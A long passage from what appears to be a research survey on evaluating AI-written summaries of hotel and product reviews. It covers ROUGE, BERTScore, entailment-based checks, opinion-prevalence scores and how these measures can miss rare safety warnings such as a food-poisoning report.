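Another explanation is that different guests were writing reviews. Nordqvist also describes a study of Tripadvisor's summaries in Singapore, which estimated that the number of new reviews fell by 27.5% after the summaries appeared, and that reviews with high ratings fell more. Suppose 80 guests give a hotel five stars and 20 give it two. The average is 4.4. If 30 of the satisfied guests stop writing reviews, the average falls to 4.1 and the ratings become more spread out, even though nobody's stay was worse. Ratings on Ctrip followed this pattern, but that doesn't prove that fewer satisfied guests were writing reviews there.

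Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, which compared hotel reviews on Tripadvisor and Expedia before and after Tripadvisor added summaries. Ratings on Tripadvisor rose and varied less, mainly because fewer guests reported unsatisfactory stays. The improvement was larger when the summary drew on more reviews. The researchers conclude that the summaries helped people find hotels that suited them.

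Changes in who writes reviews could also affect this result. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, studying the same two sites, found that Tripadvisor's reviews became fewer and shorter after the summaries appeared, while average ratings rose. The Singapore study also found fewer reviews, but the people who kept writing them wrote longer ones and gave slightly lower ratings. Both studies found that summaries discourage reviewing on Tripadvisor, but their findings on ratings conflict, so it would be premature to conclude that summaries generally leave guests better or worse off.

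Even a reliable rise in average ratings would not rule out serious harm to a few people. If 14 guests in a set of 2,000 reviews fell ill and gave one star instead of five, the average would drop by less than 0.03. If the other guests chose their hotels slightly better, their higher ratings would be enough to hide that drop.

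## Can comparison with a reference summary catch the errors?

Researchers usually test a summariser by comparing its output with reference summaries written by people about the same products or places. Each set of reviews needs its own reference, so Tripadvisor could hardly check every hotel's summary this way, but it could test its system on a few dozen hotels before launch. Whether such a test would reveal a missing illness report depends on what the references contain and how the comparison works.

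### How people write references

Many test sets have only eight reviews per item. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization*, collected 480 reference summaries, three each for 60 Amazon products and 100 Yelp businesses. Each crowdworker read eight reviews and wrote a summary about as long as one review. Workers were instructed to cover "common opinions". For example, if most reviews were negative about the sound quality, the summary should be too. Because this standard depends on how often an opinion appears, workers could leave out a lone report of food poisoning.

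The instructions can also discourage writers from attributing opinions to reviewers. *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation* (2019), which introduced CopyCat, told workers to write "This place is expensive" and avoid "Users thought this place was expensive". *Few-Shot Learning* reused Amazon products from that paper. Its instructions asked for a more formal style, but the published examples still state opinions as plain facts.

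Summarising 100 reviews at once is hard, so Angelidis, Amplayo and colleagues (2020), in *Extractive Opinion Summarization in Quantized Transformer Spaces*, split the work into stages. Their dataset, SPACE, covers 50 hotels with 100 Tripadvisor reviews each. Five judges read each review and marked the informative sentences, and those with at least four votes made the shortlist. For a typical hotel, this reduced about 900 sentences to 83. Three people then each wrote an overview of up to 100 words from the shortlist. SPACE also has separate reference summaries for six aspects: building, cleanliness, food, location, rooms and service.

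This procedure could preserve a rare warning, because the judges voted on individual sentences without having to count how many guests agreed. But the instructions advised them to avoid overly personal comments, which might exclude a guest's account of being sick overnight. The writers also had to summarize 83 sentences in 100 words.

The reference summaries in AmaSum, the dataset behind *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, are verdicts, pros and cons that professional reviewers published about more than 31,000 products. They read customer reviews, but also research products online, consult expert users and run their own tests. A reference might therefore give a battery life that no customer measured. About 81% of the words in the verdicts also occur in the customer reviews, but only 33% of the two-word sequences do. Rewording probably explains much of that gap,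 so the gap doesn't show how much information the professionals added.

Malon doubts that AmaSum's writers counted opinions, and argues that it may be impossible to write adequate reference summaries for very large sets of reviews because nobody can remember all the reviews at once.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences shared by a generated summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words. If the generated summary has c words, the reference has r words and they share m, then

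precision = m / c, recall = m / r, F1 = 2m / (c + r)

When a word is repeated, its number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. Precision is the share of the generated summary that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the summary reproduces. F1 combines the two.

Suppose the reference is "The rooms were clean but the shower was cold."

| Generated summary | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
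|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The rooms were clean and the shower was hot" | 7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B: "Bedrooms were spotless although hot water ran out" | 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Summary A reverses the complaint but scores more than six times as high as summary B, which is close to the reference in meaning. Counting longer sequences doesn't help. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, gives A 0.63 and B zero. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

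*ROUGE 2.0* (2018) describes a variant that can accept synonyms and can count only nouns and adjectives, to focus on opinions. In the example, B's score would rise to 0.50 if the software treated "bedrooms" and "spotless" as synonyms of "rooms" and "clean". A would still score 0.75, because the change from "cold" to "hot" affects only one of its four counted words.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and the score matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. If xᵢ are the vectors of the c generated words and yⱼ are those of the reference,

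precision = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way. Recall starts from the reference's words instead. "Spotless" can now match "clean", so B should do better. But "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, so A would probably keep a high score.

Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined which words the two methods match. They argue that the scores mostly reflect whether two summaries discuss the same topics rather than how much information they share. Summary A does discuss the right topics, the rooms and the shower.

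### What a mismatch can reveal

Comparison can still expose an omission if the reference contains the missing opinion. For example, if the reference is "Most guests found the rooms clean, but one reported food poisoning," comparison can expose a summary that leaves out the food poisoning. It can also point to a possible hallucination, because an invented claim usually has no match in the reference.

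| Generated summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most guests found the rooms clean." | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The full reference, followed by "Guests loved the heated pool." | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The omission lowers only recall, and the invented pool lowers only precision. F1 falls in both cases, so a researcher who reports only F1 can't tell which error occurred.

*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) found a similar division. ROUGE-1 precision correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of support but at −0.05 with ratings of coverage. ROUGE-1 recall correlated at 0.23 with support and 0.35 with coverage. In that task the model writes from passages already selected from the reviews, so ROUGE scores may be less informative when each writer chooses what to include.

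Even a large omission can leave the overall score almost unchanged. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) compared 15-tweet summaries of political tweets with references made up of the 15 tweets people considered most important. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets, three neutral ones and no pro-Democratic ones got nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1 score as a summary with six tweets from each side and three neutral ones. The two sides may have used many of the same words, and averaging over several references would also make the difference in scores smaller.

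### Gaps and inventions in the references

A claim that is missing from the reference may still be in the reviews. Bražinskas and colleagues reproduce eight reviews of a dining set. Three of the eight buyers received broken or damaged furniture, and a fourth found a scratch. The human-written reference calls the table "perfect", praises the comfortable chairs and doesn't mention damage. If a generated summary added "Three buyers received damaged furniture", its precision against the reference would fall, even though the claim is accurate.

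References also contain unsupported claims. One of the sandal references in *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization* includes the claim that the shoes "will last for years to come". The closest support in the reviews comes from one buyer whose pairs usually lasted two or more seasons and another whose last pair wore out after two years. In a reference reproduced in the CopyCat paper, a Mexican restaurant's salsa is described as having a "tangy flavor that you can't find anywhere else". Two reviewers praised the salsa, and one found it sweeter than most, but nobody called it tangy or unique. A system that made the same exaggerations would get a higher score for them.

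References for the same hotel can even contradict each other. *MOSAIC* (Singh and Choudhari, 2026) reprints the three SPACE overviews for each of eight hotels. For one hotel, two writers warn about the restaurant's lunch and dinner, while the third just calls the restaurant good. One writer lists refrigerators among the rooms' features, and another says the rooms have almost everything "except perhaps a fridge". A summary that mentions the missing fridge would match one reference and contradict another.

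Using several references reduces any one writer's influence, but it doesn't solve the problem. When Angelidis and colleagues compared the SPACE overviews with one another, the average ROUGE-1 score was 49.8 out of 100, so a generated summary could be as good as a human one and still share only about half its words with the references. Human references also did poorly on several of the fairness measures discussed earlier, and Malon found that their opinions were only slightly more prevalent than those in randomly chosen review sentences.

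### Do the scores agree with human ratings?

Bhaskar and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with their own ratings of hotel summaries from SPACE. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the summaries identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also tested scores from an entailment model, which compared the summaries' claims with the reviews themselves.

| Human rating | Correlation with ROUGE | Correlation with entailment scores |
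|---|---|---|
| Support in the reviews | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Choice of the most widely held views | −0.03 | 0.29 |

ROUGE was practically useless for ranking these summaries on either quality. The entailment scores did better, but their correlations are still modest.

AceSum had the highest ROUGE-1 score for hotels, 32.4, and the extractive system had the lowest, 19.2, yet human raters gave both the maximum rating for support. AceSum's generic sentences resembled the references, while the extractive system copied specific remarks, such as one about warm cookies on arrival. BERTScore was no more helpful, because AceSum and all the GPT-3.5 systems scored between 88 and 90 out of 100.

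The ratings varied little (average support ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 out of 3), which makes any correlation harder to detect. But ROUGE and the entailment scores were tested against the same narrow range of ratings, so the narrow range doesn't explain why ROUGE did so much worse. The researchers who designed the entailment scores also rated the summaries, so an independent test would be more convincing.

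Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that word matching penalises GPT-3.5's tendency to attribute opinions to reviewers. If the reference is "The rooms were clean", then "The reviewers found the rooms to be clean" has a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.50, while "The rooms were dirty" scores 0.75.

Length has a similar effect. In the film study by DeYoung and colleagues, GPT-4 scored low on ROUGE even though its summaries matched the critics' verdicts best. Its summaries were about four times as long as the references, and a summary that long can have an F1 score of at most about 0.40, even if it contains every word of the reference.

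A high ROUGE score can also make a system look better than it is. Bhaskar and colleagues rated FewSum lowest for choosing widely held views, although the raters agreed only slightly on this. Yet it had the highest ROUGE-1 scores in their comparison, 32.5 on Amazon products and 34.1 on Yelp businesses, while no other system scored above 27.1. FewSum had learned from human-written summaries in the same collection, which probably helped it imitate their style.

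Bražinskas and colleagues had already found that FewSum's higher ROUGE scores did not mean its summaries were much better supported. On Amazon products, FewSum scored 33.6 and CopyCat 27.9. Human judges found no support for 22.8% of FewSum's sentences and 26.7% of CopyCat's, but they also found full support for slightly fewer of FewSum's sentences, 43.1% against 46.2%.

Small differences in ROUGE are even less reliable. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied summarisation in general. When it compared only systems whose scores were as close as those in typical papers, its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero. ROUGE may still separate a very poor system from a good one, but a half-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

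The same system can get different ROUGE scores in different studies. Tay, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Red-faced ROUGE*, found that ROUGE scores vary significantly with the metric's configuration settings. This may be why FewSum's ROUGE-L score on Amazon products was 21.5 in the paper that introduced it but 29.6 in Bhaskar and colleagues' study. The two studies used overlapping but not identical sets of products, yet their ROUGE-1 scores for FewSum differed by only about one point.

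### Why word overlap did better on hotel highlights

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Real-World Summarization*. They studied short selling points that a language model had written about hotels, such as an invitation to shop at a nearby mall. Simple word overlap correlated at 0.63 with human judgements of hallucination, close to the 0.67 of the best entailment model. An older entailment model correlated at only 0.08.

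This is mostly because Schmidtová and colleagues measured the overlap between each highlight and its source, the hotel description. They used no reference summaries. If a highlight for a Dubai hotel mentions the Hudson River and the description doesn't, the unmatched words are good evidence that the detail was invented. They would be weaker evidence if they were missing only from a 100-word reference summary, because its writer had to leave out most of the source.

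The human judgements were also more informative. About 20 people assessed each of the 120 highlights, and the researchers used the percentage who saw a hallucination. This gives a finer scale than Bhaskar and colleagues' three ratings, most of which were near the maximum. Each highlight is also a single sentence about one hotel description, and a description is unlikely to contain the contradictions often found in reviews.

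The result was much weaker on a second set of 496 highlights, each marked for errors by two people. The correlation between word overlap and the presence of any error fell to 0.17, and the entailment model's correlation fell to 0.22. These annotations were unreliable, which probably explains much of the drop, but the pattern across error types is still informative. Word overlap correlated at 0.16 with information absent from the description and only 0.05 with statements that contradicted it. This may be because a contradiction can reuse nearly all the words of the original, as in the shower example.

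Overlap with a source therefore seems useful as a quick first check for invented content. It is less promising for a large set of reviews, which will contain most ordinary hotel words. Malon found it a weak guide even for single reviews. ROUGE-1 precision predicted whether a review implied a summary sentence with 65% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Comparing opinions instead of words

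A better comparison would match the opinions in a summary with those in the reference. Angelidis and colleagues used software to extract opinion phrases from each text and label their aspect and sentiment. Their aspect coverage score, an F1 score, measures whether the two texts discuss the same aspects. They also showed people a reference and asked them to choose the more informative summary from each pair. The resulting ratings could range from −100 to +100.

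| System | ROUGE-1 | Aspect coverage | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT | 38.7 | 0.76 | +50.7 |
| CopyCat | 36.7 | 0.68 | −10.7 |
| MeanSum | 35.0 | 0.61 | −23.3 |
| LexRank (picks central sentences) | 31.4 | 0.52 | −52.7 |
| The single most typical review | 31.3 | 0.75 | +36.0 |

Aspect coverage ranks the five systems in the same order as the judges do. ROUGE puts the typical review last, although the judges rated it second. The agreement shows that aspect coverage captures similarity to a reference better than ROUGE does, though five systems are too few to establish a general rule. Because the judges saw the reference but not the hundred reviews, the agreement doesn't show that the reviews support the claims in the summaries.

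Aspect coverage would also miss the error about the hot shower, because the summary mentions the right aspect. To detect such reversals, Angelidis and colleagues calculate the average sentiment of each aspect in both texts, from −1 to 1, and take the mean squared difference. An aspect that a text doesn't mention counts as 0. In the shower example, the reference has +1 for the rooms and −1 for the shower. Summary A has +1 for both, so its error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Summary B has no error if the software connects "hot water" with the shower. A summary that mentioned only the clean rooms would have an error of 0.5, so omitting a complaint increases the error less than reversing it.

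As in the film study, averaging hides disagreement. A summary with one positive and one negative phrase about the rooms scores 0 on rooms, the same as a summary that never mentions them. The score is also the same for "one guest" and "half the guests".

*OpinioRAG* uses a broader rubric to compare summaries with hotel pros and cons written by expert inspectors. The rubric covers topics, repetition, tone and whether the inspector's text supports each claim. *OpinioRAG* calls this last test "opinion faithfulness", the same name it gives to a separate score calculated from guests' reviews. A claim that many guests made would fail the rubric's test if the inspector hadn't mentioned it.

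Another approach turns a summary's claims into questions and checks whether another text gives the same answers. Malon tested one such system, QAFE, on Amazon reviews. At its best setting, it recognised only 21.5% of the cases in which people thought a review supported a summary sentence. One of its questions was "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?", which tests the type of shoe instead of the complaint about the fit. Malon took the answers from reviews, but badly chosen questions would cause the same problem with references.

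In *MOSAIC*, the ranking of two systems reversed when their summaries were compared with the references instead of the reviews. Singh and Choudhari made both comparisons on SPACE summaries using AlignScore, a model that scores how well one text supports another. Their own system, running on GPT-4o, scored 0.77 against the reviews and 0.07 against the references. A much simpler prompt for the open model Llama scored 0.44 and 0.22. The simpler prompt's summaries covered fewer aspects, so they probably made fewer claims that the references lacked.

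### Can better references solve the problem?

Singh and Choudhari, who work for Tripadvisor's tour-booking company Viator, argue that SPACE is unreliable. They found that its aspect summaries were heavily skewed towards very positive sentiment, while those from their own system were more often neutral. They checked 25 summaries on which the two disagreed, and their system had the right overall sentiment in every case. This is good evidence that some of the human references are too positive, although a sample of disagreements can't show how common the problem is. If a reference leaves out complaints, a summariser that also leaves them out would score better for it.

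They also report that only 69% of SPACE's hotel overviews cover all six of its aspects, compared with 92% of their system's. At 43 of the 50 hotels, at least one of the six most discussed themes is not on SPACE's fixed list. Value for money is one of these themes at 25 hotels. That count of 43 somewhat overstates the gap, because 13 of the extra themes are bathrooms, which a writer could reasonably cover under rooms.

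Their replacement dataset, TRECS, covers 344 tours with about 400 reviews each. Each tour has eight themes, from a total of 36. Singh and Choudhari's system wrote the summaries, and a team of people then checked and corrected them. Each tour's overview is based on its theme summaries, so the two should be more consistent than in SPACE.

This makes large references practical, but later systems are then judged against references that reflect this system's choices. MOSAIC removes rare themes before it writes, so a safety warning that appears in only one review may be missing from the draft a person checks. Editors can correct a false sentence more easily than they can notice a missing one, especially when the summary covers 400 reviews. MOSAIC's AlignScore against the references was 0.52 on TRECS and 0.07 on SPACE. More complete references may explain part of the difference, but MOSAIC also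 wrote the first draft of the TRECS references.

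## What can be caught by checking each claim against the reviews?

Reference summaries have errors of their own, so it is safer to check a summary against the reviews themselves. An entailment model can do this for far more reviews than a person could. It can expose inventions by testing whether the reviews support each claim in the summary, and omissions by testing whether the summary supports each claim in the reviews.

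### Splitting the summary and scoring its claims

Bhaskar and colleagues found that entailment models had trouble with sentences that contrast two views and with phrases such as "the reviewers said". They therefore had GPT-3.5 rewrite each summary as a list of short claims. In their example, a summary in which most people found the rooms clean but one reviewer found dust balls becomes a list that includes "The rooms were clean" and "The rooms had dust balls."

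The entailment model then compares each claim, c, with each review sentence, s. Its score, e(s, c), runs from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a clear implication. A review sentence that calls the room spotless gives "The rooms were clean" a score of 0.96, while a sentence about the shuttle service gives it a score near zero. The researchers used these scores in two ways:

top(c) = maxₛ e(s, c)

support(c) = the number of sentences s with e(s, c) > 0.75

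The top score tests whether anyone made the claim, and the support count estimates how widespread it was. The support count counts sentences, so a guest who praises the clean rooms in two sentences is counted twice.

Counting the review sentences that support each claim distinguishes claims with one supporting sentence from claims with many, which a yes-or-no check would treat alike. When GPT-3.5 summarised all of an Amazon product's reviews at once, 32% of its claims had exactly one supporting sentence and 12% had five or more. Some of the claims with one supporting sentence may be important, but a summary that presents them as the general view would be misleading.

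The three faulty hotel summaries from the first section show what the procedure can catch and what it misses. No review mentions a heated pool, so that claim's highest score against any review should be low. "All guests found the rooms clean" would probably pass, because the rewriting tends to remove words such as "all" and "most", and seven reviews support the remaining claim. A checker could catch this error by keeping the original quantifier and comparing it with the number of supporting reviews. The summary that omits the food poisoning would also pass, because reviews support all its claims.

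### How often is the entailment model right?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their model on 100 random pairs of a claim and a review sentence, all with scores above 0.5. The three researchers rated each pair from 0 to 2, where 2 meant full support and 1 meant support for the general point but not for all the details. The mean rating was 1.88, as it would be if 88% of the ratings were 2 and the rest were 1. Agreement among the researchers was moderate.

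The model had accepted all 100 pairs, so the test measures false support but not missed support. It also doesn't show how many invented claims the model would accept. If one claim has 40 genuine supporting sentences and an invented claim has one false match, 40 of the 41 accepted pairs (98%) are correct, but the invented claim still passes the check. The risk grows with the number of reviews, because the top score needs only one false match. If the model wrongly accepted one sentence in a thousand, independently each time, an invented claim would have a 59% chance of finding a match among a hotel's 900 sentences.

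Malon's dataset, ReviewNLI, provides a broader test that also covers rejected pairs. It pairs each sentence of a human-written summary with each of the eight reviews of the same Amazon product, for a total of 1,920 pairs. Three crowdworkers judged whether the review mostly supported the sentence, and a majority found support in 627 pairs, about a third.

Individual workers agreed with the majority 92% of the time, about the same as in two widely used entailment datasets. This overstates how much the workers agreed, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, and even three people tossing coins would agree with their majority 75% of the time.

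The judgements are also partly subjective. In the instructions to workers, a parent's expectation that a costume will fit a three-year-old for two more years counts as support for a sentence about its "roomy design". However, the parent's remark that the candy pocket is huge does not count as support for calling the pocket adorable.

Malon compared several automatic methods with the workers' decisions, using balanced accuracy:

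balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported pairs accepted + share of unsupported pairs rejected)

A method that rejected every pair would be right about two-thirds of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QAFE | Answers to generated questions | 0.596 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | Shared words | 0.650 |
| SuperPAL | Short statements extracted from both texts | 0.725 |
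| SummaC, by sentence | Entailment from each review sentence | 0.726 |
| SummaC, by review | Entailment from the whole review | 0.797 |

Comparing a claim with the whole review worked better because reviewers often spread one opinion over several sentences. A guest might write "We had room 12. Spotless!", and neither sentence alone implies that the room was clean. Bhaskar and colleagues used a SummaC model on single sentences, so they probably missed some support that was spread over several. But unlike Malon, they split the summaries into short claims, which should be easier to match.

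SummaC did best on whole reviews with a surprisingly low cut-off, accepting any pair with at least a 4% estimated probability of entailment. People evidently accept much looser support than the model learned to recognise from its training data, which contained no reviews. A score of 0.797 still allows for many errors, though newer language models may well do better on ReviewNLI.

### Why counting magnifies the errors

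Malon doesn't report the two error rates behind the 0.797 separately. If they are equal, the model wrongly accepts about 20% of unsupported pairs and misses about 20% of supported ones. A claim that nobody made would then seem to have 20 supporters among 100 reviews. More generally, if a share p of the m reviews support a claim, the expected count is

m × (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) = m × (0.2 + 0.6p)

Suppose the hotel in the running example had 100 reviews, with the same shares for cleanliness and noise but still only one report of food poisoning.

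| Claim | True supporters | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms were clean | 70 | 62 |
| There was noise at night | 20 | 32 |
| A guest got food poisoning | 1 | 20.6 |
| The hotel has a heated pool | 0 | 20 |

The counts rank the opinions correctly but make rare opinions look common and common ones look rarer. Someone who knew the error rates could correct each count, on average, by subtracting 20 and dividing by 0.6. But chance would typically move each count by about four, so the correction couldn't distinguish the real food poisoning from the nonexistent pool.

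The top-score rule would do even worse with this cut-off. With only ten reviews, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one was wrongly scored as supporting an invented claim. Detecting invented claims therefore requires a much stricter cut-off than counting supporting reviews does, but a stricter cut-off misses more genuine support.

These calculations assume that errors are random, but they probably aren't. An entailment model is unlikely to accept a claim about a pool based on a review about breakfast, but it might accept "clean and bright" when the reviewer wrote only "clean". Entailment checks should therefore be better at catching wholly invented claims, like those of older systems, than the small exaggerations typical of large language models.

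Comparing groups of reviewers is safer than relying on the raw counts, because a false positive rate that is equal across groups cancels out. The Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity scores, described earlier, make this comparison. Li and colleagues applied them to a balanced set of Amazon products and found that all thirteen language models covered negative reviews more than average, while COOP favoured positive ones.

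Almost all the models also favoured whichever sentiment was most common in the set. When negative reviews dominated, all six models with detailed results gave positive reviews less than average coverage. When positive reviews dominated, five of the six gave negative reviews less than average coverage. This is fairly direct evidence of a bias towards the majority, which did not show up in the average scores.

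Li and colleagues could not say how accurate their entailment model was on reviews, because they knew of no suitable test data. ReviewNLI, available since 2023, could have filled part of this gap. Test data for a similar task, condensing many arguments into a few key points and estimating how many arguments make each point, also has problems. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) found errors in how the benchmarks grouped arguments and matched them to key points, and produced a re-annotated version.

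The number of reviews is another difficulty. The hotels in the 2024 dataset from Nayeem and Rafiei have about 10,500 review sentences each, so checking 20 claims about one hotel against every sentence would take about 210,000 comparisons. They instead check each generated sentence against a few retrieved review sentences. This takes far less computation, but if retrieval misses the only review that supports a claim, the claim will look invented. They acknowledge that their scores may be of limited use where complete retrieval isn't feasible.

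### Scoring how prevalent the opinions are

Malon combines the counts into one score for the whole summary, called opinion prevalence. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the model judges that text x implies text y, and 0 otherwise. For m reviews x₁, …, xₘ and a summary with n sentences y₁, …, yₙ,

Prev = (1/mn) Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

where

τₖ = 1 − C(t, yₖ)

ρₖ = ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − C(yⱼ, yₖ))

The inner sum counts the reviews that support a sentence, and the masks τ and ρ reduce this count to zero if either mask is 0. τ is 0 if the sentence is already implied by the statement t, which is "I bought" followed by the product's name. For example, "I bought a sneaker" implies "It is a shoe". ρ is 0 if an earlier sentence in the summary implies the current one. Without ρ, repeating the most popular opinion could raise a summary's score.

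With perfect judgements, the ten hotel reviews give these scores:

| Claims in the summary | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Clean rooms, night noise | (7 + 2)/20 | 0.45 |
| Clean rooms, night noise, food poisoning | (7 + 2 + 1)/30 | 0.33 |
| Clean rooms, night noise, heated pool | (7 + 2 + 0)/30 | 0.30 |

The measure penalises the rare warning: adding the food poisoning lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.33. Adding the imaginary pool instead lowers it to 0.30, only 0.03 less. A new claim raises the average only if it is more prevalent than the existing claims are on average, and a rare warning almost never is.

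Malon scored summaries of 32 Amazon products, each with eight reviews.

| Summaries | Opinion prevalence |
|---|---|
| Three sets of human references | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Three sets of random extracts | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| CopyCat | 0.18 |
| COOP | 0.20 |
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.20 |
| Greedy extract | 0.47 |

A score of 0.24 means that the average sentence was counted as supported by about two of the eight reviews. A random extract should score about 0.125 before masking, since each sentence is supported by the review it came from. The human writers did only slightly better than random selection.

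A procedure built the greedy extract by repeatedly picking the review sentence with the most support, skipping trivial or repeated ones. The extract scored about twice as high as the human references, but the procedure used the same entailment model that calculated the scores. It would therefore tend to pick sentences that the model wrongly matches to many reviews, which may account for some of the extract's advantage. The procedure also seems to miss some repetition. Its highest-scoring summary, for a camera handle, opens with glowing praise and then a recommendation, which most readers would consider the same opinion.

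The reviews probably support the human references more than the automatic scores indicate. In ReviewNLI, people found support for the sentences of the first reference in 33% of the pairs, while the automatic score for that reference was 0.24. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 33% covers 60 products and involves no masks, but they are still a reason not to read the automatic score as a literal share of reviewers.

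Malon acknowledges the problem with rare warnings, such as that a product catches fire, which he calls tail risks. He suggests applying the measure to negative reviews only. Among the Riu Palace's one- and two-star reviews, the prevalence of serious illness was 44%, probably far higher than among all the hotel's reviews.

He also suggests writing a statement of the risk, such as "A guest got food poisoning", and using the entailment model to search the reviews for support. With a 20% false positive rate, this would flag about 400 of 2,000 reviews even if nobody had fallen ill, so a person or a stricter model would have to check the matches. Someone would also have to think of each risk in advance, because a search for food poisoning would not have found the reports of harassment at the Turkish hotel.

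### Vague claims pass easily

A summariser can do well on all these checks by writing only what is true of nearly every hotel. When Hosking and colleagues used "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel in SPACE, it scored 99.9% on SummaC. The mask for trivial statements should remove that sentence, but it wouldn't remove "The rooms are clean and comfortable", which had a prevalence of 72% across the same hotels.

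Bhaskar and colleagues call this fault genericity. They measure it by testing how strongly a system's summaries of other hotels and aspects imply the claims in a given summary. AceSum's summaries contained few unsupported claims but were the most generic, scoring 0.83, compared with 0.78 for GPT-3.5 with repeated rounds of summarising and 0.64 for the extractive system. AceSum's summaries also overused common words.

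Hosking and colleagues build a penalty for generic claims into the prevalence score:

adjusted prevalence = prevalence − α × genericness

Genericness is how much summaries of other hotels also support the summary's sentences. The researchers set α to 0.5. The table shows their results for hotels as percentages. HIRO is their retrieval system, described in the first section, and here they use it with Mistral 7B, a small open model.

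| Summaries | Prevalence | Genericness | Adjusted prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | 48.3 | 70.9 | 12.9 |
| COOP | 46.1 | 63.2 | 14.5 |
| Human references | 44.3 | 50.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted directly | 41.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| HIRO with Mistral 7B | 44.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| One random review | 18.0 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

CopyCat drops from first place to fifth after the adjustment. HIRO's lead is less informative because HIRO selects opinions that are more popular at one hotel than at others, which is close to what the score rewards. HIRO also had access to all the reviews, while the directly prompted model received only eight.

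The adjustment penalises rare warnings less. Suppose that 90% of other hotels' summaries mention clean rooms, 20% mention night noise and none mention food poisoning. The summary with clean rooms and noise then has an adjusted score of 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.175. Adding the food poisoning reduces this to 0.15, a much smaller drop than the unadjusted score's, from 0.45 to 0.33. But the adjusted score still falls, so a system designed to maximise it would leave the warning out.

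### Checking in reverse for omissions

Finding an omission requires a list of what reviewers said and a test of whether the summary conveys each item. *What Are They Talking About?* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of discussions, expresses this as a recall score. If c₁, …, cₙ are the opinions in the source, and ψ(S, cᵢ) is 1 when a reader could infer opinion cᵢ from the summary S and 0 otherwise, then

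recall = (1/n) Σᵢ ψ(S, cᵢ)

The ten hotel reviews contain four distinct opinions: clean rooms, dirty rooms, night noise and food poisoning. A summary that leaves out only the food poisoning has a recall of 3/4. Counting every mention separately gives 11 items, and the same summary then has a recall of 10/11. With hundreds of reviews, omitting one report would hardly change a score that counts mentions.

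Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), who work for the online marketplace MercadoLibre, present a method for product reviews in *FactSim*. The method counts every mention. GPT-4 extracts pairs such as (shoes, comfortable) from both the reviews and the summary. For each pair from the reviews, the method finds the most similar pair in the summary, and the average similarity is the coverage score. To look for invented claims, a consistency score compares each pair from the summary with those from the reviews.

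Similarity scores can be high even when two statements have opposite meanings. "Quick" scores 0.84 for similarity to the claim that a car is fast, and "slow" scores 0.76. If a summary describes the car as fast and leaves out a complaint that it is slow, the complaint still counts for 0.76 of a point towards coverage.

Errors can enter before a summary is compared with the reviews, as in Anghinoni and Sanchez's example of a necklace with eight reviews. Two of the buyers recommended the necklace, one of them misspelling the word, but Anghinoni and Sanchez report that GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary recommended it when the reviews had not. The summary also mentions an item sent in the wrong colour. A check would probably pass this claim because a review supports it, but that review is about a phone case and ended up among the necklace reviews.

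Other methods group similar opinions first, so that popular ones don't dominate the score. *ThreadSumm* (2026), which deals with online discussion threads, sorts the source sentences into clusters and reports the share of clusters that the summary covers. Each cluster counts equally, whatever its size. This could give a rare complaint more weight, but only if it gets its own cluster. If the food poisoning report is grouped with remarks about breakfast, "The breakfast was good" could count as covering the whole cluster.

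Checking aspects instead of opinions has the same problem. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* measures aspect coverage against the reviews instead of a reference. On hotels, HIRO scored 0.54 out of 1, while the paper's own method, running on GPT-4o, scored 0.86. That method writes about each aspect separately, so it should do well on this test. The result shows that it seldom skips a whole subject such as food. But a summary can still get full credit for food if it praises the restaurant and leaves out reports that guests fell ill.

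A stricter check needs a rule for summaries that contradict a review. *ARC* (2025), which evaluates summaries of long documents, uses GPT-4o to label each source argument as supported, missing or misrepresented. The "misrepresented" label would have to be applied carefully to reviews, because a summary like "Most guests found the rooms clean" leaves out the one guest who had a dirty room but doesn't misrepresent that guest.

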